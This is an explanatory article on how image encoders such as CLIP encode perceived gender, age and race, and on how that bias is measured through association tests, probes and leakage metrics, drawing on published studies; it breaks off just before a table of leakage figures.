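# Measuring and removing gender, age and other attribute bias in image embeddings of people

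## Image embeddings, protected attributes and what counts as bias

An image embedding is a list of numbers, usually a few hundred, that a neural network called an encoder computes from a picture. Programs use embeddings because they are much easier to compare than grids of pixels, and because a good encoder gives similar embeddings to photographs with similar content. Image search and many classifiers rely on this similarity. When a photograph shows a person, the embedding also contains information about how that person looks, including perceived gender, age and race. These are protected attributes, meaning properties that should not affect the results of, say, a search for "doctor". Removing this information is hard because the same numbers also describe clothing, tools and surroundings, which the search may need.

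### From photograph to vector

Mathematically the list is a vector, and the usual way to compare two vectors $u$ and $v$ is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds the products. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the result depend only on direction, and it ranges from −1 to 1. For $u=(3,4)$ and $v=(4,3)$ it is 24/25, or 0.96, and doubling every number in $u$ leaves it unchanged.

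Encoders are trained on different tasks. A supervised encoder learns to predict labels from a fixed list, such as the categories of ImageNet, for which crowd workers labelled 1.28 million training images. Engineers then remove the final layer, which picks the label, and use the input to that layer as the embedding. A self-supervised encoder learns without labels. One common method crops or recolours a photograph to make two altered copies, then trains the encoder to give both copies similar vectors.

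CLIP, a family of paired image and text encoders from OpenAI, learns from captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. Each training step takes $N$ pairs, embeds every image and every text, and fills an $N\times N$ table with their cosine similarities $s_{ij}$. Training pushes up the $N$ entries that belong to true pairs and pushes down the other $N^2-N$. The image half of the loss is

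$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, is a number that CLIP also learns. The text half swaps the roles of image and text, and the full loss averages the two. With $N$ at 32,768, every image competes against 32,767 wrong captions at once. The supervision consists only of which text belongs to which image, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes in its account of the method. Nobody tells the encoder what to look at.

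Image search uses the result directly. The program embeds the query with the text encoder, computes its cosine similarity to every stored image, and returns the closest ones. Wang, Liu and Wang (2021), in *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, ran the query "a person is cooking" through CLIP on Flickr30K, a collection of captioned photographs, and 2 of the top 10 images showed women. An invented example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose that the first coordinate tracks cooking and the second tracks gender. A man cooking gets (0.8, 0.6), a woman cooking gets (0.8, −0.6), and the query lands at (0.98, 0.2). The similarities come out at about 0.90 for the man and 0.66 for the woman. Both photographs show cooking equally well, but a slight male lean in the query puts the man first. (The real count of 2 in 10 does not prove such a lean, since the collection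 might simply hold fewer women cooking.)

Zero-shot classification assigns an image to one of the classes a user types in, with no further training. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", and the text encoder embeds the resulting sentences. CLIP divides each image–sentence similarity by the temperature $\tau$, converts the results into probabilities, and chooses the class with the highest probability. For example, a photograph of someone in a white coat might have similarities of 0.24 to "doctor", 0.26 to "nurse" and 0.15 to "guard". At a temperature of 0.01, the lowest that CLIP's training allows, the gap of only 0.02 between the top two classes is enough to label the person a nurse, with a probability of 88% against 12% for "doctor".

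### Why encoders learn gender and age unasked

The usual way to check whether embeddings encode a protected attribute is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the attribute from the embeddings alone. Radford and colleagues trained one on CLIP embeddings of the faces that Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) collected in *FairFace*. It classified gender correctly for 96.5% of faces in the category White and 97.7% of the others. Its accuracy on age, which was divided into nine bins, was 63% to 64%. Zero-shot CLIP, which used no FairFace labels, classified gender correctly for 95.9% and 97.2% of the same two groups.

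Image embeddings encode gender and age partly because photographs show visible cues to them, such as beards, hairstyles and wrinkles. Captions often name what these cues suggest ("a man", "a little girl"), so an encoder trained to pick the right caption out of 32,768 does better if it represents them. They are also useful to a self-supervised encoder, because a person's looks help to distinguish one photograph from another.

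The other part is what appears alongside gender in web images. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) audited a public collection of about 400 million image–caption pairs on which several CLIP models were trained. They ran a person detector over it, kept 199.9 million boxes around people, and used a classifier to assign a perceived gender to each. About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, but only 17% of the images with people show both. A caption describes the whole image, so when a photograph of a woman is captioned "nurse", nothing in the pair ties the word to her uniform rather than to her hair or face. Men appear with crime-related words 57% more often than their share of the data would predict.

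Girrbach and colleagues then tested whether such pairings predict what CLIP learns. For 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", they computed the share of matching images that show women, counting only images with a single gender. They compared this share with how much closer CLIP places the word to photographs of women than to photographs of men. A linear fit explains 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on which photographs represent men and women. This is strong evidence that the data matter, though it is a correlation across words. Nobody retrained CLIP on rebalanced captions to test whether the bias would fall. The same analysis for race was inconclusive because too few concepts co-occurred with non-white people. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) supports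 the same conclusion about the data. It compared 131 CLIP models and found that the choice of training dataset predicted bias far better than the architecture did.

### Four things that go by the name of bias

Sometimes "bias" means only that a probe can recover the attribute from the embedding. CLIP is biased in this sense, because a probe can recover gender from its embeddings with 97% accuracy. This harms nobody by itself, but it means that any program that takes the embeddings as input can use gender.

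More specifically, bias can mean that one group's images lie closer than another's to a stereotyped trait. For example, photographs of women may be closer to the word "nurse" than photographs of men are. Association tests measure this by comparing average similarities.

Bias can also mean unequal results for the people a finished system is used on. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) had a CLIP model choose among 42 occupations for 25,416 images from the *FACET* benchmark (Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues, 2023). The model labelled 78.2% of the female doctors as nurses, against 39.4% of the male doctors. It correctly identified 13.4% of the female doctors and 37.2% of the male doctors. The gap was reversed for nurses, with 44.9% of the men and 83.1% of the women identified correctly.

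Finally, a model may strengthen a correlation already in its training data. *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from imSitu, a collection of photographs of activities. Women cook twice as often as men in the data, but trained models predict cooking three times as often for women as for men.

Curing one of these can leave the others in place, and a little algebra shows why. Write an image's embedding as $v=c+a\,g$, where $g$ is a direction that tracks gender, $a$ is +1 for men and −1 for women, and $c$ is everything else in the picture. A class with text vector $w$ then scores

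$$w\cdot v = w\cdot c + a\,(w\cdot g)$$

If $w\cdot g=0$, gender has no direct effect on the score, even though a probe can recover $a$ perfectly. Deleting $g$ reduces the score to $w\cdot c$, but if women's photographs contain more kitchens and children, the two groups still get different results.

The bias measured in CLIP's classifications depends on the probability threshold and the list of classes, as well as on the image embeddings. When Radford and colleagues used CLIP to label photographs of members of Congress from a list of 300 occupations, the top labels for both sexes included "lawmaker" and "legislator". Lowering the threshold from 4% to 0.5% revealed the stereotyped labels "nanny" and "housekeeper" for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. In another test, CLIP put 35.0% of the faces of 3- to 9-year-olds into classes such as "criminal" or "animal". Adding the class "child"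 cut that to 4.3% without changing the image embeddings.

A model can reproduce a bias in its training data without amplifying it, for example by predicting cooking twice as often for women as for men when the training images have the same ratio. Balancing the training data does not reliably reduce bias. Wang, Zhao and colleagues built training sets in which each label occurred equally often with men and with women, but the models' outputs still revealed more about gender than the labels could explain. They suggest that this happens because unlabelled content stays unbalanced. If children often appear in cooking scenes, and more often with women than with men, a model can learn to associate cooking with children and therefore with women.

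### Where the labels come from

All of these measurements need gender and age labels for the people in the photographs. The main datasets use quite different methods to assign these labels.

| Dataset | Size | Source of the labels | Gender values | Age values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 108,501 faces | Crowd workers | Male, female | Nine bins, from 0–2 to 70 and over |
| FACET | 32,000 images, 50,000 people | Trained annotators | More stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, non-binary, unknown | Under 25, 25–65, over 65, unknown |
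| COCO and Flickr30K | About 123,000 and 31,000 images | Words in captions | Male, female, neutral | None |
| IMDB-WIKI | 523,051 face images | Celebrity profiles | Male, female, unknown | Computed from the date of birth |
| UTKFace | Over 20,000 faces | An algorithm, with a human check | Male, female | Single years, 0–116 |

FairFace's labels record how crowd workers perceived each face. Kärkkäinen and Joo showed each face to three workers and accepted any answer that at least two gave. If all three differed, they asked three more and dropped the image if those workers did not agree either. They then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the faces where its predictions differed from them. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022), which uses FairFace, writes "black-annotated" instead of "Black" as a reminder that the category was chosen by someone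 other than the person pictured.

Gustafson and colleagues had trained annotators from six countries judge "perceived gender presentation" for FACET because, they argue, nobody can determine gender purely from an image. Annotators could also answer that they could not tell, and did so for about 11% of people on gender and 21% on age. FACET's terms forbid training on the annotations, so a practitioner can test a debiasing method on it but has to fit the method on other data.

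COCO and Flickr30K contain images of everyday scenes and have no gender labels of their own, so researchers derive labels from the human-written captions. In the version that Wang, Liu and Wang use, an image is "male" if at least one of its captions contains a masculine word and none contains a feminine word, "female" in the reverse case, and "neutral" otherwise. The neutral category therefore includes couples, empty streets, and a lone woman whose captions all call her "a surfer". Their paper defines gender as biological sex, which captions cannot establish because they record only what a stranger saw and chose to mention. Girrbach and colleagues partly separate the neutral cases by splitting them into "mixed", for images that show both a man and a woman, and "unclear".

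Age labels taken from profile data can be wrong, even though they look reliable. For *IMDB-WIKI*, Rothe, Timofte and Van Gool collected names, genders and birth dates from IMDb and Wikipedia, then computed each person's age from the birth date and the year of the photograph. They assumed that an image with a single face shows the profile's owner, and many of the images are stills from films that took years to produce. They say they cannot vouch for the ages.

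AICIP, the group that distributes UTKFace, states that the DEX algorithm estimated the age, gender and race labels and that a human annotator double-checked them. Rothe and colleagues developed DEX and fine-tuned it on their celebrity photographs. The labels therefore depend partly on a model's estimates and partly on one person's perception. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) objects that UTKFace's racial categories reflect the views of the people who made them and that its two gender categories erase people who fit neither.

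Binary labels leave out non-binary people, and adding a third category helps little if almost nobody is in it. FACET has 95 people out of 50,000 in its non-binary category. Yasser and colleagues were left with 55 such images across all their occupations, with at most 10 in any one, and excluded the group from their statistical tests. Labels can also depend on the cues that a study wants to examine. Girrbach and colleagues compared their classifier with human judges and found that it sometimes assigned gender based on clothing when most of the person was hidden, so "gender" in such labels partly reflects clothing.

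Age bins have a different weakness, which is that their boundaries vary between studies. *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females* (2025) merges FairFace's nine bins into young (0–19), adult (20–49) and old (50 and over), while FACET divides ages at 25 and 65. A person of 55 is old in the first and middle-aged in the second, so two papers that both report bias against "older" people may be describing different people. Bins are also crude at their edges. With cuts at 20 and 50, a 20-year-old is grouped with a 49-year-old but not with a 19-year-old.

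### Alike overall, or alike within the label

Suppose the labels are good enough. A practitioner still has to decide what fair treatment would look like, and there are two candidates. Let $A$ be the group, $Y$ the true task label (an occupation, say) and $\hat Y$ the system's prediction. Under the overall aim, a class comes up equally often for both groups:

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=y\mid A=b)$$

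Under the within-label aim, the system treats people alike if they share the true label:

$$P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,A=a)=P(\hat Y=y\mid Y=y,A=b)$$

Kärkkäinen and Joo use a condition of this second form, equalized odds, to test whether a gender classifier works equally well for every race. The doctor and nurse figures above apply the same idea to occupations by comparing women who are doctors with men who are doctors.

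The aims conflict when the groups differ in how often they hold the label. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 20 of 100 men are nurses. A perfect classifier identifies every nurse and so meets the within-label aim, but it labels 60% of the women and 20% of the men as nurses. To bring both rates to 40%, it would have to miss 20 female nurses and wrongly label 20 men as nurses.

The conflict also applies to the embedding itself. The overall aim, taken strictly, requires that no probe do better than chance at telling the groups apart. Anyone who knows which of these 200 people are nurses can guess "woman" for each nurse and "man" for everyone else, and be right 140 times, or 70%. So if an embedding identifies the nurses perfectly, it also allows gender to be predicted better than chance, whatever method produced it. The within-label aim requires only that gender be unreadable among nurses and among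 non-nurses, so the embedding can still separate nurses from non-nurses.

The overall aim is at least a coherent choice for searches with gender-neutral queries. Wang, Liu and Wang adopt it, expecting a search for "a person is cooking" to return roughly equal numbers of men and women, whatever the collection contains. They do not apply it to queries that name a gender, where the system should use that attribute. The within-label aim is better suited to recognising what a particular person does, because forcing equality would produce wrong answers about individuals. However, it assumes that the task labels are correct. FACET lets annotators give a second class to someone in scrubs who could be a doctor or a nurse. If annotators use gender to decide such cases, a system that satisfies the within-label aim does so relative to labels that reflect their stereotype.

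### The origin in word vectors

The idea of removing a direction from embeddings came from work on text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings trained on Google News and found that one direction captured much of the gender difference between words. They removed it from gender-neutral words, so that "nurse" ended up equally far from "he" and "she", and kept it for words such as "queen" that are gendered by definition. They credit Schmidt with independently proposing a simpler method that removed gender from every word. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Multibias-mitigated and Sentiment Knowledge Enriched Transformer for Debiasing*, later applied the procedure to image features, using IMDB-WIKI photographs instead of word pairs. The distinction between g
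ender-neutral words and words gendered by definition doesn't carry over cleanly to images, because a single photograph of a nurse shows the occupation and the person together.

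## Testing for stereotyped associations between images

The Image Embedding Association Test can check whether an encoder links men to careers and women to family life by comparing photographs of people with photographs of offices and homes. Steed and Caliskan (2021), in *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, adapted it from a test for word vectors that Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in 2017. Both tests copy the design of the Implicit Association Test in psychology, which times people as they pair words or pictures. Someone who pairs flowers with pleasant things faster than insects with pleasant things presumably associates flowers more strongly with pleasantness. The image test uses cosine similarity instead of reaction times. Researchers still use it. *I-CARE* (2026), for example, applies it to pictures from image generators before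 and after the generators unlearn something.

### From four sets of pictures to one number

The tester chooses two target sets, $X$ and $Y$, such as photographs of men and of women, and two attribute sets, $A$ and $B$, such as pictures of careers and of family life. Each target image $w$ then gets a score, computed from the embeddings:

$$s(w,A,B)=\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a)-\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

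A positive score means that the image lies closer, on average, to the career pictures than to the family pictures. The men's scores alone would prove little. Family pictures show people and office pictures may not, so any photograph of a person might lean towards family. What matters is the gap between men and women, which the test divides by the standard deviation of all the scores to get an effect size:

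$$d=\frac{\text{mean}_{x\in X}\,s(x,A,B)-\text{mean}_{y\in Y}\,s(y,A,B)}{\text{std}_{w\in X\cup Y}\,s(w,A,B)}$$

By convention, a $d$ of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A negative $d$ means the association is the opposite of the expected stereotype.

The gap could also be luck. To judge this, the program pools the men and women, divides the pool into two equal halves in every possible way, and counts how often a division produces a gap at least as large as the real one:

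$$p=\Pr_i\big[S_i\ge S\big]$$

Here $S$ is the total of the men's scores minus the total of the women's, and $S_i$ is the total for one half of division $i$ minus the total for the other.

With forty images in each group, there are about $10^{23}$ possible divisions, so a program may try only a random sample of them. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) tried 10,000 random divisions in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*.

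### A worked example

Suppose two images of men score 0.10 and 0.06, and two images of women score −0.02 and 0.02. The means are 0.08 and 0, and the sample standard deviation of the four scores is about 0.052, so $d$ is about 1.55. That is almost twice the threshold for a large effect. (Dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$ in the standard deviation would give 1.79, so it helps to know which version a paper uses.)

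But four images can be assigned to two groups of two in only six ways. The six values of $S$ are 0.16, 0.08, 0, 0, −0.08 and −0.16. The real division has the highest, so $p$ is 1/6, or 0.17, which is the lowest value possible with two images per group. Three images per group allow 20 divisions and a minimum $p$ of 0.05, while six allow 924 divisions. Steed and Caliskan write the formula with ">" instead of "≥", which taken literally would give $p=0$ here. Sirotkin and colleagues count ties, as the formula above does.

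The example also shows that $d$ is a poor measure of how large a gap is. If all four scores were a hundred times smaller, $d$ would still be 1.55. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (2019) shows that in the word version of the test, $d$ is always 2 or −2 when each target set has one word, however small the similarities. The raw gap, 0.08 in the example, is therefore worth reporting next to the effect size. *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* (2024) proves that $d$ rises as the scores within each group become more alike, and that the test can show no bias when associations exist. For instance, if half the men score 0.10, the other half −0.10 and every woman 0, both means are 0 and so is $d$.

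### The original study

Steed and Caliskan tested two encoders trained on ImageNet without its labels. iGPT learns by predicting the next pixel, much as a language model predicts the next word, and SimCLRv2 learns by matching altered copies of the same photograph. The tests were repeats of 15 that psychologists had run on people. Where the original test used words, the researchers searched Google Images for those words and took the first results that met their rules, such as a plain background and no watermark. The pictures of families had to show equal numbers of men and women.

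Some of the results, with $p$ in brackets, were:

| Expected association | Pictures per target group | iGPT | SimCLRv2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men with careers, women with family | 40 | 0.62 (<0.01) | 0.74 (<0.001) | 1.10 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | 0.44 (0.02) | −0.10 (0.67) | 0.93 |
| Young with pleasant, old with unpleasant | 6 | 0.42 (0.24) | 0.59 (0.16) | 1.23 |
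| Flowers with pleasant, insects with unpleasant | 35 | 0.34 (0.07) | 1.69 (<0.001) | 1.35 |
| Light skin with pleasant, dark with unpleasant | 7 | 1.26 (<0.01) | −0.19 (0.71) | 0.73 |
| Thin with pleasant, fat with unpleasant | 10 | 1.67 (<0.001) | −0.30 (0.74) | 1.83 |

The human figures are comparable in sign but not in size, because they come from reaction times.

Eight of the 15 human biases appeared in at least one encoder at the lenient threshold of $p$ below 0.1. Two of the eight come from an old and a modernised version of the same test about weapons. Still, 13 of the 30 results pass the threshold, when only about three would by chance. Steed and Caliskan also ran the test on 1,000 random regroupings of the flower and insect pictures, and 10.3% came out below 0.1, close to the 10% expected if the $p$-values are accurate for random groups. This check cannot reveal whether two groups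 of pictures differ in some irrelevant way, such as lighting.

The age test found an effect of 0.59, which would count as medium but is not significant with only six faces per group. Steed and Caliskan think such tests probably fail to reach significance because they use too few pictures, and they rightly do not conclude that the encoders have no age bias.

They then collected new photographs, 20 each of White men, White women, Black men and Black women, and ran 16 further tests on iGPT. The career effect was 0.97 between White men and White women, but only 0.20 between White men and Black women, which was not significant. Black men were more closely associated with careers than White men were (0.89). The largest effect they discuss was 1.46, between White women and Black men, with White women closer to the pleasant pictures. Their table lists a larger effect, 1.51 between White and Black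 women, although they call it insignificant in the text.

The new pictures also changed the overall results for gender, even though the encoder was the same. With equal numbers of Black and White people in the photographs, the career effect rose from 0.62 to 0.81 and the science effect fell from 0.44 to 0.00. The science stereotype may differ by race, but the conclusion about gender and science depended on which set of pictures was used.

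The choice of layer matters just as much, so a claim that iGPT is biased is incomplete unless it names the layer. An encoder computes its result in stages, called layers, and an embedding can come from any of them. Steed and Caliskan used the 20th of iGPT's 48 layers because classifiers work best on embeddings from around there. When they used the final layer, which predicts pixels, the career effect dropped from 0.62 to 0.04 and the flower effect changed sign, to −0.32.

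### Networks that have learned nothing

Steed and Caliskan published the code, pictures and stored embeddings from *Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT)*, and several groups have reused them. Two of these groups also ran the pictures through an untrained network, which has random weights and so cannot have learned a stereotype.

Sirotkin and colleagues detected 13 social "biases" even in an untrained ResNet-50, a common image network. They suspected that the pictures themselves were responsible, so they shuffled the pixels of the target images, which destroys every face and object but keeps the overall mix of colours and brightness. Eleven of the 13 biases remained. Their explanation is that the pleasant pictures and the photographs of light skin contain brighter pixels, while the unpleasant pictures and the photographs of dark skin contain darker ones. A random network still gives similar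 vectors to similarly bright pictures.

He, Griffin and colleagues (2021) had the same trouble in *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection*, which tested whether blurring or swapping faces in the training photographs would change an object detector's associations. An untrained detector, included for comparison, scored 1.83 on weight and 1.53 on skin tone, both with $p$ below 0.001, and 1.14 on race. They concluded that these results cast doubt on the test's validity. Their disability test again shows the problem with small sets. It has four pictures in each target group, so the eight pictures can be split into two equal groups in only 70 ways, and seven differently trained detectors all got a $p$ of 0.071, which is 5/70.

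iGPT's effects for skin tone (1.26) and weight (1.67) are smaller than the untrained detector's, so they are poor evidence that iGPT learned anything about skin or weight. SimCLRv2, whose training distorts the colours of pictures, had no significant effect on either test, which fits the brightness explanation. The gender results are better evidence of learned associations, because the untrained detector had no significant effect on careers (0.25) or science (0.07). It scored −1.00 on age.

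Steed and Caliskan's safeguard is a test with flowers and insects. People almost everywhere prefer flowers to insects, so an encoder that represents what pictures mean should place flowers nearer to pleasant pictures. If an encoder fails this test, there is little reason to trust its results about people. All nine detectors in the study by He and colleagues failed, including the trained ones, placing insects closer to the pleasant pictures. But passing is not enough, since brightness could also bring flowers closer to the pleasant pictures. A better safeguard is to run the same pictures through an untrained copy of the encoder and see how much of the effect appears there too.

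### Same training data, different associations

An encoder's associations depend on more than its training data. Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 tests on 11 self-supervised ResNet-50 encoders, all trained on ImageNet. At $p<0.01$, the contrastive encoders, most of which learn to place matching pictures close together and others far apart, showed 8 to 12 biases each, while an encoder trained to recognise how far a picture had been rotated showed none. The difference between five contrastive encoders and five others was just significant ($p=0.045$). Accuracy did not explain the differences in bias, since one of the least accurate encoders was among the most biased.

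*A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) examines vision transformers, which split an image into patches and process them as a sequence. Of the six encoders in the table, three learn by matching different views of the same image and three by predicting pixels or hidden patches.

| Encoder | Learns by | Men with careers | Men with science | Young with pleasant | Flowers with pleasant |
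|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-MoCo | Matching | 1.41 | 0.13 | −0.15 | 1.68 |
| ViT-DINO | Matching | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.99 | −0.12 |
| ViT-MSN | Matching | 0.14 | −0.31 | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| BEiT | Predicting | 0.65 | −0.09 | 0.18 | −1.02 |
| iGPT (small) | Predicting | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.66 | −0.55 |
| ViT-MAE | Predicting | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.11 | −1.15 |

The career association has the same sign in all six, so it is the most dependable gender result from these pictures. The race association is much less consistent. BEiT places pictures of European Americans closer to pleasant pictures than those of African Americans (1.28), while ViT-MAE, trained on the same collection, does the reverse (−0.81).

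Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that encoders trained by prediction are more biased than those trained by matching. The last column weakens that conclusion, because all three predicting encoders reverse the expected association for flowers and insects. The predicting encoders also show strong skin-tone effects, from 0.96 to 1.31, whereas no matching encoder shows a positive effect. An encoder that reconstructs pixels must encode brightness, so at least part of the extra "bias" may come from lighting.

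The age result is the least reliable. For a large version of BEiT, raising the input resolution from 224 to 512 pixels per side cut the age effect from 1.59 to 0.01. Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the large iGPT and found an age effect of −0.40, whereas Steed and Caliskan had found 0.42. Differences in layer or image preparation might explain the disagreement, but with six faces per group, even small changes can reverse the sign.

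They also changed the training data directly, using an image generator to make 159,393 edited copies of ImageNet pictures in which, for example, a woman replaced a man. Training from scratch with the extra pictures lowered the gender effect in ViT-MoCo from 1.25 to 1.04 but raised it slightly in ViT-MAE, from 0.50 to 0.55. So the training data influence the association, but the same change can have different effects depending on how the encoder learns.

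The least biased layer also varies between models. In Sirotkin and colleagues' contrastive encoders, the biases grew towards the final layers, but in the matching transformers they declined.

### 131 CLIP models

All these studies used a few encoders and largely the same pictures. Ghate and colleagues tested 131 CLIP models, with between 102 million and 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets. They ran 26 association tests on each model, producing 3,406 effect sizes. Because CLIP also embeds text, they could compare photographs of women with pleasant words, or women's names with pleasant pictures. Every test was about pleasantness, and none covered careers or occupations.

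Ghate and colleagues also replaced the pleasant and unpleasant pictures, which addresses the complaint that the originals were arbitrary. They took the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant pictures from OASIS, a set of 900 pictures rated by 822 people. With these and a matching list of rated words, the variance of the effect sizes fell by 4.8% overall and by 34% in the tests that used only text, so the gain for images was modest. Choosing pictures by their ratings also doesn't equalise their content or brightness. The pleasant set includes lakes, rainbows and two babies, and the babies make it awkward to use in a test about age. The unpleasant set includes two pictures of Ku Klux Klan rallies.

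The average effects, across images and text, were:

| Expected to be more pleasant | Mean $d$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments, against weapons | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| Flowers, against insects | 1.34 | 0.45 |
| Women, against men | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| European Americans, against African Americans | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Young people, against old people | 0.01 | 0.74 |

CLIP models pass the flower test easily. About 79% of effects have the expected sign. The average for age is near zero because old people are closer to pleasantness in photographs while young people are closer to it in text, and the two effects cancel out. A debiasing method that corrected CLIP for a presumed prejudice against old faces could therefore push it in the wrong direction.

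Ghate and colleagues based their finding about training data on a regression of effect size on the dataset, its size, the architecture and the number of parameters. Only the dataset was significant at their threshold of 0.01. The reference dataset was Conceptual 12M, whose makers replaced people's names with a generic marker for "person". Effects were on average 0.35 higher in models trained on OpenAI's original data, and 0.33 higher in those trained on LAION data, than in models trained on Conceptual 12M. The largest increase, 0.61, was for DFN, which a neural network selected from a bigger pool called CommonPool to improve performance.

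Ghate and colleagues infer that filtering for quality makes bias worse. The comparison with CommonPool supports this, since models trained on CommonPool data had effects only 0.40 above the reference, though the confidence intervals overlap. DataComp is evidence against it, because it is also a filtered selection from CommonPool and its figure is 0.36. The regression also pools all 26 tests, 8 of which are about flowers or weapons, so a model that recognises flowers better will tend to raise the average without being more prejudiced about people.

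Models that performed better on 35 classification and retrieval tasks had stronger flower and instrument effects, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.82. The pattern was much less consistent for people. In the tests with images only, better models had somewhat stronger race effects (0.35). In the tests that paired photographs of people with pleasant and unpleasant words, the gender correlation was −0.51, so the advantage of women over men shrank as performance improved. Age had no significant correlation. The finding that better models are more biased therefore rests mostly on the flower and instrument associations, which few people would want to remove.

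An encoder's association scores correlate with bias in at least some of its uses. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) found an average rank correlation of 0.83 between these scores and the skew in zero-shot retrieval, which ranks results by the same cosine similarities.

Those cosines can themselves mislead. In many encoders the embeddings bunch together in one part of the space, so that a few directions dominate every comparison and hide differences along the others. In the language model GPT-2, two randomly chosen embeddings have an average cosine similarity of 0.997. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, correct for this by whitening, which subtracts the mean embedding $\mu$ and rescales the space so that every direction has equal variance:

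$$z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of a large reference sample. They repeated ten standard word tests on seven language models, and more than 30% of the 70 results gained or lost significance, with effects moving in both directions. They tested only text, but point out that the image version uses the same cosines.

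## Measuring what embeddings reveal and how they treat groups

Association tests cover only the traits the tester thought of, and their results can depend on small choices. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (Berg, Hall and colleagues, 2022) compared faces with sentences such as "A photo of a good person" and found that minor changes in wording could turn a positive effect into a negative one. A probe needs no list of traits because it tests only whether embeddings reveal gender or age. Other measures assess how a search engine or classifier uses that information.

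### Probes and their baselines

To build a probe, a practitioner splits a set of labelled photographs in two, computes all the embeddings, and trains a classifier on the first part. The usual choice is logistic regression, which learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ and predicts

$$P(\text{woman}\mid v)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot v+b)}}$$

The result is the share of people in the second part whose attribute the probe predicts correctly. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with FairFace photographs and ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP encoders. The probes predicted gender correctly for 94.7% of faces, race for 71.4% and age for 60.2%. Random guessing among the two genders, seven races and nine age bins would give 50%, 14.3% and 11.1%.

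Random guessing is too easy a baseline when the groups differ in size. In the COCO images that Wang, Zhao and colleagues used for training, 16,225 show men and 6,601 show women, so answering "man" every time is right 71% of the time. A probe that scored 72% on these images would have learned almost nothing. Comparing the probe's accuracy with the share of the largest group, or testing it on equal numbers from each group, avoids this problem.

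A second baseline comes from randomly shuffling the attribute labels and retraining the probe. Nothing connects the shuffled labels to the pictures, so the scores from many shuffles show how much luck can contribute to a score. With 100 test images, half of them women, about 95% of the shuffled scores should fall between 40% and 60%, so a real score of 58% would be weak evidence. Shuffling also exposes some mistakes, such as choosing the probe's settings by their score on the test images, because that raises the shuffled scores too. It does not reveal when the same person appears in both the training and test sets. In a celebrity collection like IMDB-WIKI, a probe could recognise the individual instead of the gender, so all photographs of one person should go into the same set.

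Logistic regression is a linear probe, which can use only a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers. If it succeeds, the groups differ along some direction, and a cosine similarity with a text embedding can reflect that difference. If it fails, the attribute may still be present in another form. Suppose men's embeddings lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women's at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with equal numbers at each point. Each coordinate averages zero in both groups, so logistic regression does no better than chance, yet the product of the two coordinates is 1 for every man and −1 for every woman. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can learn that pattern. If it fails too, the attribute is probably hard to recover, though a larger network or one trained on more photographs might still succeed.

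Neither kind of probe shows that anyone is worse off. To test whether a model uses the information, researchers have to alter that information and check whether the results change. Yasser and colleagues did this by replacing the output of selected parts of a CLIP encoder with its average over all images, and found that some occupation labels changed.

### Leakage and amplification

Wang, Zhao and colleagues applied a probe to a model's predictions instead of its embeddings. In COCO, plates appear more often with women than with men, so even a perfectly correct list of objects gives some information about gender. Their measure separates this unavoidable information from any that the model adds.

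They train a classifier, which they call an attacker, to guess gender from the true labels of each image. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage, $\lambda_D$. They train another attacker on the outputs of the model, and its accuracy is the model leakage, $\lambda_M$. These two numbers are not yet comparable, because a model makes mistakes and random mistakes would weaken the hint. So they flip true labels at random until the labels are as inaccurate as the model, and measure the dataset leakage again. Bias amplification is the difference at equal accuracy $a$:

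$$\Delta=\lambda_M(a)-\lambda_D(a)$$

They use the F1 score for $a$, which combines the share of predicted labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model predicts. The attackers' data contains equal numbers of men and women, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The models were ResNet-50 networks that predicted objects in COCO or activities in imSitu, and nobody asked them to predict gender. All the leakage figures are percentages:

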